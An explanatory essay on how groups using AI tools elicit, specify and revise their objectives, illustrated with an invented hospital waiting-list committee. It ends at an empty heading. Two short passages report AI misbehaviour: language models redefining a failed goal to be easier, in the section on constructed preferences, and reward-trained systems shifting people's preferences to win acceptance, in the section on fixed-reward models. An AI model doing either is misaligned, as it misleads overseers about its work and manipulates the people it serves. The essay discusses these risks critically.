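# Eliciting and Revising Objectives in Group Deliberation about AI-Assisted Decisions

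## Objectives, trade-offs and the parts AI can play in a group decision

A group that makes a decision with the help of an AI system has to settle what it wants the decision to achieve. Some groups write down their aims at the start and give them to the system. Others find during discussion that they disagree about their aims or have never thought them through, and have to work them out as they go. The methods for doing this come mainly from decision analysis, the formal study of how to make hard choices, and from deliberative democracy, the theory and practice of having citizens discuss a question before anyone decides it. More recently, researchers have added language models that interview participants, sort their comments or draft statements for them.

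A hypothetical hospital has a very long waiting list for planned surgery. Its board has bought an AI tool that predicts each patient's likely outcome if the operation comes sooner or later. The tool can sort the list in any order, so the board asks a committee of surgeons, a theatre manager, a family doctor and two patients to choose one. At the first meeting, everyone agrees that the order should be fair and that urgent cases should go first.

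The agreement lasts until they discuss two actual cases. A man has waited longer than anyone for a new hip and is in steady pain. A woman joined the list last month with a condition that may worsen fast. A surgeon calls the woman urgent because delay could do her lasting damage, while one of the patients in the group calls the man urgent because he can neither work nor sleep. The manager takes "fair" to mean first come, first served within each clinical category. The family doctor replies that her poorer patients reach the list later and sicker than others, so a queue is unfair to them from the start.

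This scene is close to real hospital practice. An algorithm already in use in the north-west of England estimates the risk of surgical complications for patients on the waiting list, using more than 200 million records from 46 countries, according to NHS England's *Risk stratification of waiting lists in Cheshire & Merseyside*. The quarrel over words also happens in practice. In spring 2022, about 50 residents of Coventry and Warwickshire spent twelve hours in online workshops on how their hospital trust should order its list. Patel, Sanichar and Beckett (2022), in *Prioritising the elective care waiting list in Coventry and Warwickshire*, report that the participants valued fairness but each had a different idea of it. Some wanted people to wait in line, subject to clinical urgency, while others wanted fair health outcomes, for example by operating first on those who would take longer to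 recover. Feldman, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Ethical Management of Elective Surgery Waiting Lists*, found the same split among ethicists, who use "fairness" and "equity" interchangeably for both equal treatment and equal outcomes.

The meaning of "urgent" is no more fixed. Mos, de Graaff and colleagues (2026), in *They Are Not Going to Be Happy*, interviewed six physicians and watched eight planners at work in a Dutch academic hospital. The physicians give each patient an urgency score from A to K, but no national or hospital guideline defines how to choose the letter. One physician said that the codes almost never fit and that the usual choice was simply six weeks. A planner said that a patient whose operation has fallen through several times goes ahead of one with a higher score. The study is small and covers only one hospital, but it shows that an urgency score can leave out a lot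 that matters when scheduling patients.

### The vocabulary

In *Value-Focused Thinking*, the decision analyst Ralph Keeney uses "value" for anything a person cares about in a decision. One of the patients on the committee, for example, thinks that people who never complain should do no worse than people who do. (The Dutch planners admitted that they often schedule frequent callers sooner, to be done with them.) An objective states a value as an aim for one decision and gives it a direction, so that people can use it to compare options. Keeney writes each objective as a verb and an object, so the committee might write "reduce the harm that patients suffer while they wait".

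A preference is a ranking of options or outcomes. The manager prefers a points system to strict date order, but that alone does not reveal her objectives, since she might have several reasons. A measure is a quantity that stands for an objective when people compare options, such as days on the list for harm from waiting. Measures are often narrower than what people care about. Keeney's *Creativity in Decision Making with Value-Focused Thinking*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, gives the example of air pollution. People who set standards have usually looked at parts per million of each pollutant, while those affected also care about health, visibility and jobs. Days on the list have the same weakness, because a day of waiting harms the man with the bad hip more than it harms a patient without pain.

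A fundamental objective is one that people want for its own sake within the decision at hand, while a means objective is one they want only because it helps with another. "Keep the operating theatres full" is a means objective for the manager, who wants more patients to get treatment. Keeney gives a longer chain for an oil pipeline, in which following safety procedures helps to ensure sound construction, which prevents accidents and so saves lives. He warns against scoring options on means and fundamental objectives together, because that counts the same benefit twice. If the committee gave marks for full theatres and again for reduced harm, a rule that filled the theatres would get credit for the treated patients both times.

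A trade-off is how much of one objective a person or group would give up for a stated gain in another. Keeney asks whether it is worth 30 million dollars to cut an offshore platform's yearly chance of failure from 2 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000. For the hospital, the question is how much longer the average patient should wait so that fewer deteriorate. "Safety matters more than speed" doesn't answer that question without amounts for each.

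Elicitation is any procedure that gets people to state objectives, values or trade-offs, such as interviewing each patient member of the committee alone before the meeting. Deliberation is discussion in which people give reasons and may change their minds because of them. In the Coventry workshops, many participants first worried that patients would game a new system, but by the third workshop they increasingly thought that most patients would not and that the gains outweighed the risk. The invented committee deliberates when the manager hears the family doctor's case against the queue and has to answer it.

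Sensemaking is building and correcting a shared picture of what a situation means. Guan and Rieh (2026), in *Envisioning Sensemaking in Multi-Human, Multi-Agent Collaborative Knowledge Work*, contrast Karl Weick's view that people act first and find the meaning afterwards with Brenda Dervin's view that they set out to bridge a gap in their understanding. In a group, they argue, sensemaking produces a provisional shared understanding that is good enough to act on together. The committee might believe at first that the order of the list decides who has surgery next. Mos and colleagues found that beds and the length of the operation mostly decided this, so patients who needed long operations tended to wait longer even with high urgency scores. A committee that learned this about its own hospital would see its problem differently and might change its objectives.

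### Objectives fixed first, or left open

The simplest way to use the hospital's tool is to specify the objectives first. The committee agrees on a list of objectives and chooses a measure and weight for each, and the tool computes the order that scores best or recommends one of several rules. Keeney makes a strong case for starting with values. People usually start with the available options and then ask what is good or bad about each, which he calls backward. Clear objectives help a group invent better options and show which information is worth gathering, since a fact that bears on no fundamental objective cannot help the choice. They also give outsiders something to check the tool against.

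In the other way of working, the objectives stay provisional while the group interprets the problem, looks at options and argues. The committee might start from "urgent cases first", ask the tool to order patients under two different rules, and see who moves up or down. Suppose patients with several mild conditions end up at the bottom under both rules, and no member had thought of them. The committee then has to decide whether its objectives left something out. The Coventry organisers used invented patients for a similar purpose, asking participants to think through what each factor would mean for people unlike themselves.

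The two approaches differ partly in degree, since Keeney himself finds it useful to go back and forth between values and options, provided that values lead. When an option scores well but still looks wrong, a committee with fixed objectives will check the data or distrust its own reaction, while one with open objectives will also ask whether the objectives were right. However, a member who dislikes the result can then keep reopening the list of objectives until a favourite option wins. Fixing the objectives first seems clearly better for a routine choice with settled aims, but if a committee has not yet agreed what "urgent" means, doing so would mostly hide the disagreement in the weight given to urgency. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether a group can reason its way to new ends at all as it works.

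### Disagreements that a yes or no conceals

Suppose the committee splits over whether to move patients from the poorest areas up the list. Its members may disagree partly about how the change would affect overall health and how far it would narrow the gap between rich and poor. Researchers can study these effects, and Gibbs, Griffin and colleagues (2025) set out to estimate both for England in *Prioritizing Patients from the Most Deprived Areas on Elective Waiting Lists*. But the family doctor and the manager could accept the same estimates and still disagree, because one would give up some total health for a smaller gap and the other would not. In Coventry, few participants thought that living in a deprived area should count. The objections were partly to using a person's address as a measure of income and partly about what a waiting list is for, which no forecast can settle.

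One rough test is to ask each side what it would conclude if the other side's predictions were correct. If the disagreement disappears, it was about facts. Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026), in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, argue that uncertainty about a fact calls for inquiry, competing proposals call for deliberation, and conflicting interests may call for negotiation. Designers have begun to build such distinctions into software. *Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?* (2026) describes a prototype in which an AI argues from values opposed to the user's and is instructed to work out whether the two sides disagree about what causes what or about which moral commitments come first.

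Medical and ethical questions are not always easy to separate. Feldman and colleagues stress that defining "clinical need" takes ethical judgement, for instance on whether a patient's social circumstances count, although the term sounds like a medical fact. A committee can therefore believe that its argument about an urgency score is medical when it is partly ethical.

Many AI decision tools leave no room for any of this, because the system makes a recommendation and the person can only accept or reject it. *Towards Human-AI Deliberation* (Ma, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) identifies two problems with this arrangement. People who see a recommendation first rarely think analytically about it, so they follow bad advice or ignore good advice. People also often agree with part of the system's reasoning but can only respond to the recommendation as a whole.

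In a group the second problem is worse. Suppose the tool proposes an order and the committee votes. A surgeon rejects it because she thinks the tool underestimates how fast one condition worsens. A patient rejects it because he thinks prolonged pain should count for more. The manager accepts it because it keeps the operating theatres full, and the family doctor accepts it because she expects it to help her poorer patients. The committee records two votes for and two against. A better prediction model might change the surgeon's vote, but it wouldn't change the patient's, because his complaint is about an objective. If the order goes through anyway, the result can, as Mirsky and colleagues put it, "conceal whose priorities prevailed".

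Some experimental evidence supports treating verdicts and reasons separately. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) gave 121 people a values questionnaire and then showed them three AI advisers on eight everyday dilemmas. One adviser matched both the decision and the reasons that the person's values favoured, one matched only the decision, and one matched only the reasons. When asked which adviser they would consult, people most often chose the one that matched only their reasons and recommended the opposite decision (40% of choices). The participants chose alone, and the researchers inferred the favoured decision from the questionnaire, so the result does not carry over directly to committees. It does suggest that whether people accept a recommendation is a poor guide to whether they share the values behind it.

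One alternative, from Ma and colleagues, is to break a decision into dimensions, ask the person for an opinion on each, and have the AI discuss the points where it and the person differ. In their exploratory test, on predicting graduate admissions, this improved accuracy and reliance compared with a conventional assistant that explained its recommendation. That task had a right answer, though. At the hospital, an opinion on "time waited" could be a prediction or a priority, and the interface would still have to ask which. The other is "evaluative AI", which *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) proposes. The user chooses which possibility to examine, and the system supplies evidence for and against it, without having to recommend anything. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) adds that users can weigh trade-offs this way, and that the extra effort makes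 most sense where the stakes are high and there is time to explore. The hospital committee meets both conditions.

### The parts AI can play

Recommending is only one of the jobs that a group can give to an AI system.

- An interviewer asks people about their own views, like the "AI reflector" of Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, a chatbot that questioned participants for seven minutes before a group discussion without arguing for a side.
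- An organiser of comments sorts and summarises what people have written, sometimes thousands of contributions at once.
- A drafter of statements, or AI mediator, turns what members have written into a text that they can endorse, amend or refuse.
- A calculator of consequences predicts what each option would do, as the English surgical-risk tool does for complications.
- An adviser recommends an option and gives reasons for it.
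- A stand-in produces the answers that an absent person might give, such as a patient too ill to attend.

In *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) favour AI that prompts reflection, summarises and clusters opinions, and moderates discussion, because none of these requires the machine to reach conclusions on people's behalf. Most people on the hospital committee would probably want the same limit. Few of the Coventry participants were comfortable with a computer finalising the order of a list without human intervention. In the study by Park and colleagues, participants chose to have no adviser 12% of the time when the AI would only be consulted on a task, and 38% of the time when it would act for them.

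The line is hard to maintain because summarising also involves judgement. Guan and Rieh point out that when AI interprets material, users may lose sight of how it chose its sources, handled conflicting readings and decided what to leave out. If the organiser files the patient's remark about sleepless nights under "complaints about delays", the group may lose an objective before anyone has debated it. Enríquez and colleagues acknowledge a version of this risk, noting that AI summaries often underrepresent minority views. The risk also applies when AI serves as a calculator, since someone has to decide which consequences it will calculate.

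### The order of the work

A committee that leaves its objectives open still needs a sequence to follow, and one workable sequence has seven steps. First, the committee asks each member separately what matters to them in ordering patients. It lists the answers as objectives and separates means from ends. It then maps where members disagree, and whether they disagree about predictions or priorities. Next, it drafts statements of what members agree on and what they don't. It weighs the objectives against each other using actual amounts of waiting and harm. It revises the objectives when a case or an argument shows that the list was wrong, which may mean returning to an earlier step. Finally, it justifies each change to the people it affects, including the man with the bad hip if he has moved down the waiting list.

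## Why objectives may be unsettled before deliberation begins

Suppose the chair of the hospital committee asks every member to write down what the order of the waiting list should achieve, and the answers are short and vague, and some contradict each other. This could happen for at least four reasons. Members may have objectives that did not come to mind as they wrote, or objectives too vague to rank patients by. They may have had no settled view until the chair asked, and formed one while writing. Or they may know what they want but face two good rules so different that neither is better. The reason matters because a remedy for one problem can do harm in another. For example, a reminder helps a member who forgot an objective, but it can also give an objective to a member who had none.

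### Objectives that do not come to mind

People care about many things that they are not thinking about at the moment. Fehige (2001), in *Instrumentalism*, gives the example of a loving father who is busy repairing a dripping tap. He isn't thinking about his children, but they are no less dear to him. Fehige therefore tests whether a person desires something by asking whether it would please her if she pictured it fully while calm, sober and undisturbed. By that test, a surgeon may want patients to know where they stand even if she left this off her list of objectives. Picturing a patient who has heard nothing from the hospital for a year might be enough for her to realize it.

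Forgetting of this kind seems common. In experiments, people who listed their objectives left out many that they called important once they saw them. The remedy is a prompt, such as a description of a particular patient, a set of categories or another member's list of objectives. When a prompt works, the member usually recognizes the forgotten objective quickly, but quick recognition is weak evidence because people also agree readily to anything that sounds good. A chair can check by asking how the new objective would change the order of the list and what the member would give up for it.

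### Objectives too vague to choose by

Everyone on the committee remembered "urgent cases first", so prompts will not help with it. The members have to work out what it means, and Aristotle seems to rule this out in the *Nicomachean Ethics*: "We deliberate not about ends but about means." He says a doctor does not deliberate about whether to heal, nor a statesman about whether to produce law and order. They assume the end and consider how to reach it. Instrumentalism, a related modern doctrine, holds in Fehige's definition that the choice of means can be more or less rational but the ends themselves cannot. If that is right, the committee can reason about which patients will deteriorate, but when the surgeon and the patient disagree about what urgency is for, neither can be more reasonable than the other.

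Kolnai (1962) took the opposite view in *Deliberation is of Ends*. Aristotle's own example of a doctor provides part of the answer to him. A doctor at the bedside takes the goal of healing for granted, but on a committee the same doctor has to weigh one patient's healing against another's comfort. The doctor may also once have asked whether to become a doctor at all.

Wiggins (1980), in *Deliberation and Practical Reason*, offered a different reply. The Greek phrase that translators render as "means" covers anything that contributes to an end, including whatever would count as achieving it. Someone who wants an interesting holiday can often book one easily, but she has only a vague description of what she wants, so she looks for a specification that would satisfy her and that she could carry out. Wiggins likewise reads Aristotle's remarks on choice as being about how different people specify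 the human end. Scholars still dispute this reading, and some hold that for Aristotle ends come from nature and social roles, so reflecting on them is not deliberation. Whatever Aristotle meant, the quarrel over "urgent" looks much more like the search Wiggins describes than like a search for means.

The American pragmatist John Dewey wrote of "ends-in-view", aims that guide what a person does next and that she may revise as she learns what pursuing them involves. In *Theory of Valuation* (1939), he borrowed Charles Lamb's comic tale of villagers who discover roast pork when a house burns down, and who then burn down a house whenever they want more. The villagers are absurd because no sensible person values an end without considering what achieving it requires. "Nobody should wait more than a year" might look like a good objective for the hospital until the members learn which other patients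 would have to wait longer.

The philosopher Henry Richardson argued in his dissertation, *Rational Deliberation of Ends* (1986), that people can rationally establish, specify and reconcile even ultimate ends, meaning those they value solely for their own sake. *Specifying Norms as a Way to Resolve Concrete Ethical Problems* (1990), an article by Richardson, sets conditions for one norm to count as a specification of another. The new norm must add relevant detail, such as who, what, when, how or why, and anything that satisfies it must also satisfy the original.

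The committee could specify "urgent cases first" like this:

1. It asks why urgency matters and answers that waiting does harm. The objective becomes "operate first on patients whom waiting would seriously harm".
2. It asks what kind of harm. A surgeon proposes "lasting damage". The woman whose condition may worsen now goes near the top, while the man with the bad hip falls to the bottom.
3. The two patients on the committee refuse to accept that result. The members return to "seriously harm" and specify it again, as lasting damage or pain that prevents work or sleep.
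4. It asks over what period, and settles on harm that is likely within three months, because the surgeons do not trust longer forecasts.
5. It asks who judges the pain, and decides on the patient's own report together with an examination.

The deliberation happens mostly in the third step, where the members specified what taking serious harm seriously meant. This differs from finding a better means to an end, because their end was not yet in a usable form, and from simply exchanging one end for another, because both versions are ways of taking serious harm seriously. For Richardson, one specification is more reasonable than another if it fits better with people's other commitments, a standard close to reflective equilibrium in philosophy.

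An instrumentalist can still say that the members wanted to reduce suffering all along and were only discovering what causes it. That seems right for the three-month limit, which depends on how good the forecasts are. It is less convincing for the decision to count lost sleep alongside lasting damage, because no fact about the patients would have settled that choice.

*Practical reasoning about final ends* also considers the doubt that ordinary people never deliberate about an ultimate end and that only philosophers talk about one. A hospital committee can avoid this doubt because it only has to specify an objective for one decision. A bigger difficulty is that two specifications may fit a person's other commitments equally well. In a group, each member may reach a coherent specification that differs from everyone else's. Richardson suggests how his model might extend to deliberation between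 people, but coherence within each member's view does not guarantee agreement among them.

An objective may be vague if committee members agree on its wording but disagree about how it applies to particular patients. The committee can clarify it by applying the wording to cases, revising it and applying it again. Prompting members for more objectives would lengthen the list without making this one clearer.

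### Objectives that form while people answer

Specification starts from an aim with enough content to guide the search. Psychologists have found cases where people seem to lack such an aim. The best known is preference reversal, which Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (1971). They showed 173 students pairs of bets. In one pair, the safe bet gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The long shot gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. The average payoffs are $3.95 and $3.94.

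The students first chose the bet they would rather play from each pair. Later they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price they would accept to sell each one. Someone who prefers the safe bet should ask more for it, but 127 of the 173 students (73%) put a higher price on the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet. Nobody played these bets for money, but the two researchers later found the same pattern among gamblers in a Las Vegas casino.

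The usual explanation is that people answer a question about price in dollars, so it draws their attention to the dollars they could win, while a choice between bets draws attention to the odds. Slovic concluded in *The Construction of Preference* (1995) that people often build a preference when asked for it, using whatever the question makes prominent. If he is right, the hospital committee could have the same problem. Members may think mostly about weeks when asked how many extra weeks the average patient should wait so that fewer deteriorate, but mostly about suffering when asked to choose between two patients. The two answers could imply quite different weights.

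This evidence is easy to overstate. The students presumably all wanted more money and less risk, but they had no stable trade-off between the two. The bets were also unfamiliar, and a patient who has lived with pain for a year probably has firmer views about pain than a student has about a bet. It therefore seems safest to expect group members to construct their preferences mainly when they face a trade-off they have never had to make.

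Some decision analysts have designed their methods for objectives that are not yet settled. In *Decision Science or Decision-Aid Science?* (1993), Bernard Roy, a founder of the European school of decision aiding, contrasted realist analysts, who try to describe preferences that already exist, with constructive analysts, who build a model together with the decision maker. A constructive model is good if it helps the decision maker form a view and defend it. *Problem Solving Through Human-AI Preference-Based Cooperation* (Dutta, Kaufman and colleagues, 2024) applies the same idea to experts who work with AI on problems such as writing software. The expert starts with an informal request. As expert and system compare drafts, they refine the request into a model of which drafts are better. The paper acknowledges that this makes manipulation possible, since language models that fail at a goal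 have sometimes redefined it to be easier.

When objectives form in this way, one careful question is not enough. The chair should ask about the same trade-off in at least two forms, show each member where their answers conflict, and let them decide which answer to keep and why. Each member then has a judgement they have thought about and can explain, though there may be no answer to whether they held it beforehand.

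### Options that are on a par

A committee may remember all its objectives, define them well and keep them stable, and still be unable to say which of two rules is better. Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, argues that in some such cases there is nothing more to find out. She begins with what she calls the small-improvement argument, which earlier philosophers had used. Let A and B be two options, and A+ a slightly improved version of A.

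1. A is neither better nor worse than B.
2. A+ is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.
4. Therefore A is not better than B, not worse than B, and not equally good.

A career as a corporate lawyer and one as a philosopher can be described so that neither seems the better career. If the lawyer's salary then rises by $1,000, the legal career improves, but it hardly seems better than the philosophical one. If the two careers had been exactly equal, any improvement to one would have made it the better career, so they were not equal. The argument works only if all the comparisons use the same standard, here goodness as a career.

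Suppose that rule A for the hospital puts the risk of lasting damage first, rule B puts time in pain first, and the members conclude that neither is better. The manager then improves rule A by adding a text message that tells patients their place in the queue. Even so, probably nobody who was torn between the rules would now consider the matter settled.

Many philosophers have concluded from such cases that the options are incomparable. Chang thinks this overlooks a fourth relation, which she calls being "on a par". Mozart and Michelangelo were creative in such different ways that neither seems more creative than the other, and they don't seem equally creative either. Chang imagines a series of sculptors running from Michelangelo down to a very bad one, each slightly worse than the one before in a single respect. Mozart is clearly more creative than the last sculptor, so those two are comparable.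 If one small change of this kind cannot make comparable people incomparable, then Mozart is comparable with every sculptor in the series, including Michelangelo.

A sceptic can reply that one option is better, or that the two are equal, and that nobody knows which. Chang first answers with the example of someone who tries a cup of coffee and a cup of tea. She may judge that neither tastes better to her, and that a slightly more fragrant tea would still not beat the coffee. She can hardly be ignorant of what tastes better to her. The sceptic might accept this but say that careers are different, so Chang describes an appointments committee comparing the published work of two philosophers. The members read everything, consult widely, argue at length and conclude that neither has shown more talent. Chang thinks they have positive evidence for that verdict, and don't just lack evidence for another.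 This case resembles the hospital's, but it is less convincing than the coffee example because a thorough committee can still be wrong.

The other main reply, which is still disputed, appeals to vagueness. "Better" may be vague, as "bald" is, so that it is indeterminate which of the usual three relations holds. *The small improvement argument* (2008) contends that Chang's starting argument cannot distinguish this possibility from real incomparability. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that the series of sculptors resembles the old puzzle about removing grains from a heap, with "is comparable with" as the vague term. Chang replies that neither of her arguments depends on vagueness. John Broome has argued for the stronger claim that vagueness rules out such hard cases, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, several philosophers have published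 counterexamples to the principle he relies on.

The committee does not have to settle which diagnosis is right, although the diagnosis affects what to do next. If the members are ignorant, they should gather more information. If "better" is vague in their case, they can choose a cutoff and acknowledge that they chose it. If the rules are on a par, they may choose either, and Chang holds that they can give themselves a reason to stick to one by committing to it.

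Commitment also protects against a problem that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates with career choices. The hospital could move from rule A to a slightly worse version of rule B because the two are on a par, and later to a slightly worse version of rule A for the same reason. Each switch looks defensible, yet the hospital ends up with a worse rule than it started with. Broome answers that people may change their minds provided they disown the earlier choice. A committee that keeps its objectives open can disown an earlier choice only if it remembers what it chose and why.

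*Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2021) applies the idea of parity to the design of AI systems. It distinguishes normative uncertainty, where a standard exists but the machine has not yet learned it, from normative indeterminacy, where no prior standard or consensus exists. More data can reduce the uncertainty, but indeterminacy requires deliberation among the people the system affects. The paper looks for hard choices at several stages of design, including the choice of what a model represents. For example, if the hospital's tool has no data on pain, rule B is excluded before the committee meets. If the developers add a pain score, they have to decide whose account of pain it records. The paper recommends channels for dissent at each stage, and it would keep open the option of not building the system if dissent persists.

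Dobbe and colleagues stretch Chang's concept of parity, which describes how two options compare by one standard. They acknowledge that they are reinterpreting it for several stakeholders, which they say makes hard choices political. But when a surgeon firmly prefers rule A and a patient firmly prefers rule B, they disagree, and neither of them faces parity. Commitment resolves parity, while disagreement may call for bargaining or a vote. Dobbe and colleagues' practical point still holds for both situations, since a larger dataset would not identify the right rule in either.

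### The fixed-reward model

Dobbe and colleagues oppose a simpler view that has better-developed mathematics. In that view, people have a fixed reward function, a rule that assigns a number to every outcome according to how much they want it, and the machine does not yet know this function. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) describes the standard version as a game in which a human and a robot receive the same reward, R(s, h, r; θ). The reward depends on the state of the world s, the human's action h, the robot's action r and some parameters θ, which only the human knows. The robot starts with a probability distribution over possible values of θ and updates it as it observes the human's actions.

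The original paper, *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), illustrates this with a simulated robot on a grid where some places are worth more than others. The human steers for the first half of the game while the robot observes, and then the robot acts alone from a random starting point. A human who just collects as much reward as possible goes straight to the best place and stays there, so the robot learns little about the rest of the grid. If the human instead tries to inform the robot, they visit both high-reward areas, and the robot estimates the rewards much more accurately. Malik and colleagues found the same kind of teaching in larger problems, using a method that also relaxes the assumption that the human is perfectly rational.

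Under the model, an instruction is evidence about what people want, so a system has reason to ask questions and to stay cautious while it is unsure. The model also explains why the most useful example is often not the one a person cares about most. A patient on the hospital committee might teach the tool more by comparing two invented patients who differ only in pain than by describing the man with the bad hip. Finally, the model gives the committee something definite for the tool to get right or wrong. Without that, it would be hard for them to complain that the tool had misread them.

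The distinction between means and fundamental objectives can also explain some apparent changes of mind. Suppose a committee gives up strict date order after learning that who has surgery next depends largely on which beds are free. It has dropped a means objective, but its fundamental objectives may be the same as before. Much of what people call changing their goals is probably like this, and anyone who claims that a group's objectives really changed should rule this out first.

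The assumption that the human knows θ is hard to reconcile with the preference-reversal experiment, in which students gave conflicting answers about the same bets. A modeller could treat one answer as an error, but the errors mostly run in one direction, so someone has to decide which question revealed the true preference. Parity is also hard to represent, because a reward function gives every option a number, and any two options must then be either ranked or equal. Chang argues for this reason that standard utility functions may not adequately represent rational preferences.

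Preferences can also change over time, so a system that earns reward for satisfying them can do so by shifting them. If the hospital trains its tool on how often the committee accepts the proposed order, the tool could raise that rate by predicting what the members want, or by mostly showing them comparisons that lead them to want what it already proposes. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) shows mathematically that methods that assume fixed preferences can reward such influence without anyone intending it. The paper compares eight ways of defining alignment when preferences change, and finds that each either permits undesirable influence or makes the system too cautious. Stuart Russell and Anca Dragan worked on both this paper and the 2018 one with Malik, so the criticism comes partly from people who developed the fixed-reward model.

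The view that objectives are fixed before deliberation has a more abstract version, in which the fixed objective is what people would want after all the thinking and discussion they would endorse. The machine's task is then to predict where that process would end. This version is much stronger, and a recent argument about the limits of automation must refute it to succeed.

### Targets that only interaction settles

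In *The Boundaries of Automation* (July 2026), Fourati, Schütze and colleagues ask why people should stay involved in a task once AI can do it well. One answer is that AI still makes mistakes or lacks something that people have, but this reason may weaken as AI improves. Another is that people value taking part, or need to take responsibility. Their main argument rests on a third answer, which they call target emergence. A target is whatever at least partly determines what counts as success. In some tasks, the target is not fully determinate at the start and becomes so only through interaction, such as comparing drafts. They argue that better AI does not remove target emergence, because it is a feature of the task.

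The main example in Fourati and colleagues' paper is someone who asks an image generator for a modern coffee shop and, after seeing several pictures, realises that she wants a warm, quiet neighbourhood café. The first pictures may have matched her request perfectly, but she now rejects the request itself. The paper distinguishes three possibilities. Interaction reveals a target if she had wanted the café all along but lacked the words, refines a target if it makes a broad wish more specific, and constitutes one if it changes the standard by which she judges the pictures. Formally, the next target depends on the whole history of the interaction, so knowing the first target may not be enough to work out the last. Fourati and colleagues accept that other tasks, such as converting units and formatting references, have clear targets, and AI can simply do them.

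The strongest objection is that a sufficiently capable AI could predict where the interaction would end. It would draw the café at once because it could predict that the woman would settle on it. It might also tell the hospital committee which rule its members would endorse after ten meetings, making the meetings unnecessary.

The paper makes several replies, some stronger than others. One is that small uncertainties accumulate. If a target has two possible values and a 5% chance of switching at random in each round, the chance of predicting its whole path correctly over 100 rounds is at most 0.95 to the power of 100, or about 0.6%. But the objector only needs to predict the endpoint. The best guess about the endpoint is right about 67% of the time after ten rounds and about 50% of the time, no better than chance, after 100. Prediction fails in this model because the target never settles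 and moves only by chance. People who change their minds for reasons may be much more predictable, especially if the same arguments tend to persuade them. Another reply, that some interactions never reach an endpoint, is sound but doesn't help with a committee that has to adopt a rule by a certain date.

The paper is more persuasive when it grants that the prediction is correct. The woman might still reject the café if it were the first picture she saw, because she has not yet made the comparisons that would lead her to want it. The AI could add an explanation that convinces her, but Fourati and colleagues argue that the explanation would then serve the same purpose as the longer exchange. The interaction would be shorter, but it would still take place.

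That may be true, but if one well-chosen explanation can replace ten meetings, very little human participation remains. It also becomes hard to distinguish helping someone form a view from talking her into one. The paper distinguishes them by whether people can still recognise, inspect, contest and redirect the influence on them. And if the system can already predict what she would come to want, it is unclear why her acceptance should matter so much. The natural answer is that people should be able to endorse their own aims for reasons they understand. That is a good answer, but it relies on the value of participation, which the argument from emergence was supposed to do without.

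There is little direct evidence on whether people's targets exist before they interact or form as they do. Fourati and colleagues propose a test for path dependence, in which people who start with similar targets see different but equally plausible sequences of proposals. If they end up with systematically different targets, that would be hard to explain if targets were fixed from the start, although ordinary learning or unstable preferences could produce similar results. Until someone runs such studies on groups, it seems reasonable to believe that some targets form during interaction, but we can't be sure how many.

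The paper extends its claim to groups only briefly, but the case for it may be stronger there. To predict what the hospital committee will conclude, an AI would have to forecast what each member would come to think, who would speak first, whose story would move the others and what they would be willing to concede. A good forecast would still be useful as a proposal for the members to argue with, but it matters when they hear it. If the course of the discussion affects its outcome, an early proposal from the AI or from a confident surgeon could shape the rest of the discussion. That is a reason to ask members what they care about before they have heard either proposal.

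## Asking participants about their values before they meet

Suppose a surgeon opens the hospital committee's first meeting by defining urgency as the risk of lasting damage. A patient on the committee had planned to talk about pain and lost sleep. To do so now, he would have to contradict a doctor in front of other doctors, so he may decide that he misunderstood the word and say nothing. If he does speak, he will probably argue in the surgeon's terms, about which conditions cause lasting damage. Interviewing him alone before the meeting would have recorded what he originally meant by urgency.

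Separate interviews can also help members who are not afraid of anyone in the group. People often have an opinion on a policy without knowing how it would work, and they overestimate how well they understand it, which psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth. In research that Li and colleagues review, people who had to explain step by step how a policy would work became less sure that they understood it and less extreme in their views. Listing reasons for a position had much less effect. The psychologists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber suggest this is because human reasoning evolved mainly for arguing with others, so people who think alone meet no resistance and mostly find support for what they already believe.

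The political theorist Robert Goodin has more faith in private reflection, which he calls "deliberation within". He and Simon Niemeyer found that members of citizens' juries changed their minds more while they gathered information and reflected than during the formal discussion. Both views could be right if private thought works best with some mild challenge, which an interviewer can provide.

### Conducting the interview

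Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, observe that people usually talk about their values in terms of goals, rules or slogans. Their interviewing method, together with the instructions that Li and colleagues gave their AI reflector, suggests a better sequence. With the patient on the committee it might go like this:

1. The interviewer describes two invented patients and asks who should have the next free slot. He picks a woman with a bad back over a man who has waited two months longer.
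2. The interviewer asks what he paid attention to. He says that she cannot sleep and has stopped phoning the hospital. If he had answered with a rule, such as "worst pain first", the interviewer would ask what good the rule protects. If he had no answer, the interviewer could ask for a story from his own life, or about someone he admires and what that person would notice.
3. The interviewer separates what he knows from what he assumes. He believes that patients who stop phoning fall behind, so the interviewer asks how a phone call changes the date of an operation. He knows that it happened to him and assumes that it happens to others.
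4. The interviewer asks how someone who disagrees would reason. He suggests that nobody can measure pain, so some patients would exaggerate it.
5. The interviewer reads back a summary, that he cares about patients who don't complain. He corrects it. He means patients who have given up complaining because nobody answered.

Under its instructions, the AI reflector may ask once for the main consideration behind a view, but it should not keep asking why, since that only collects more support for the same position. It may raise one competing consideration, but not a series of objections, which would make people defensive. It replies in two or three sentences, without praise, and saves the last minutes for a summary.

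An AI interviewer could question all the members on the same evening. *Can AI interview?* (Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues, 2026) reports a study that randomly assigned 41 university students to text interviews with either an AI system or a trained non-expert. Both kinds of interview took about the same time, but the AI asked more than twice as many questions, and students wrote about 65% more in response to it. Only students interviewed by the AI skipped questions. The study is small, and a longer account of what someone cares about is not necessarily more accurate.

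### The AI reflector experiment

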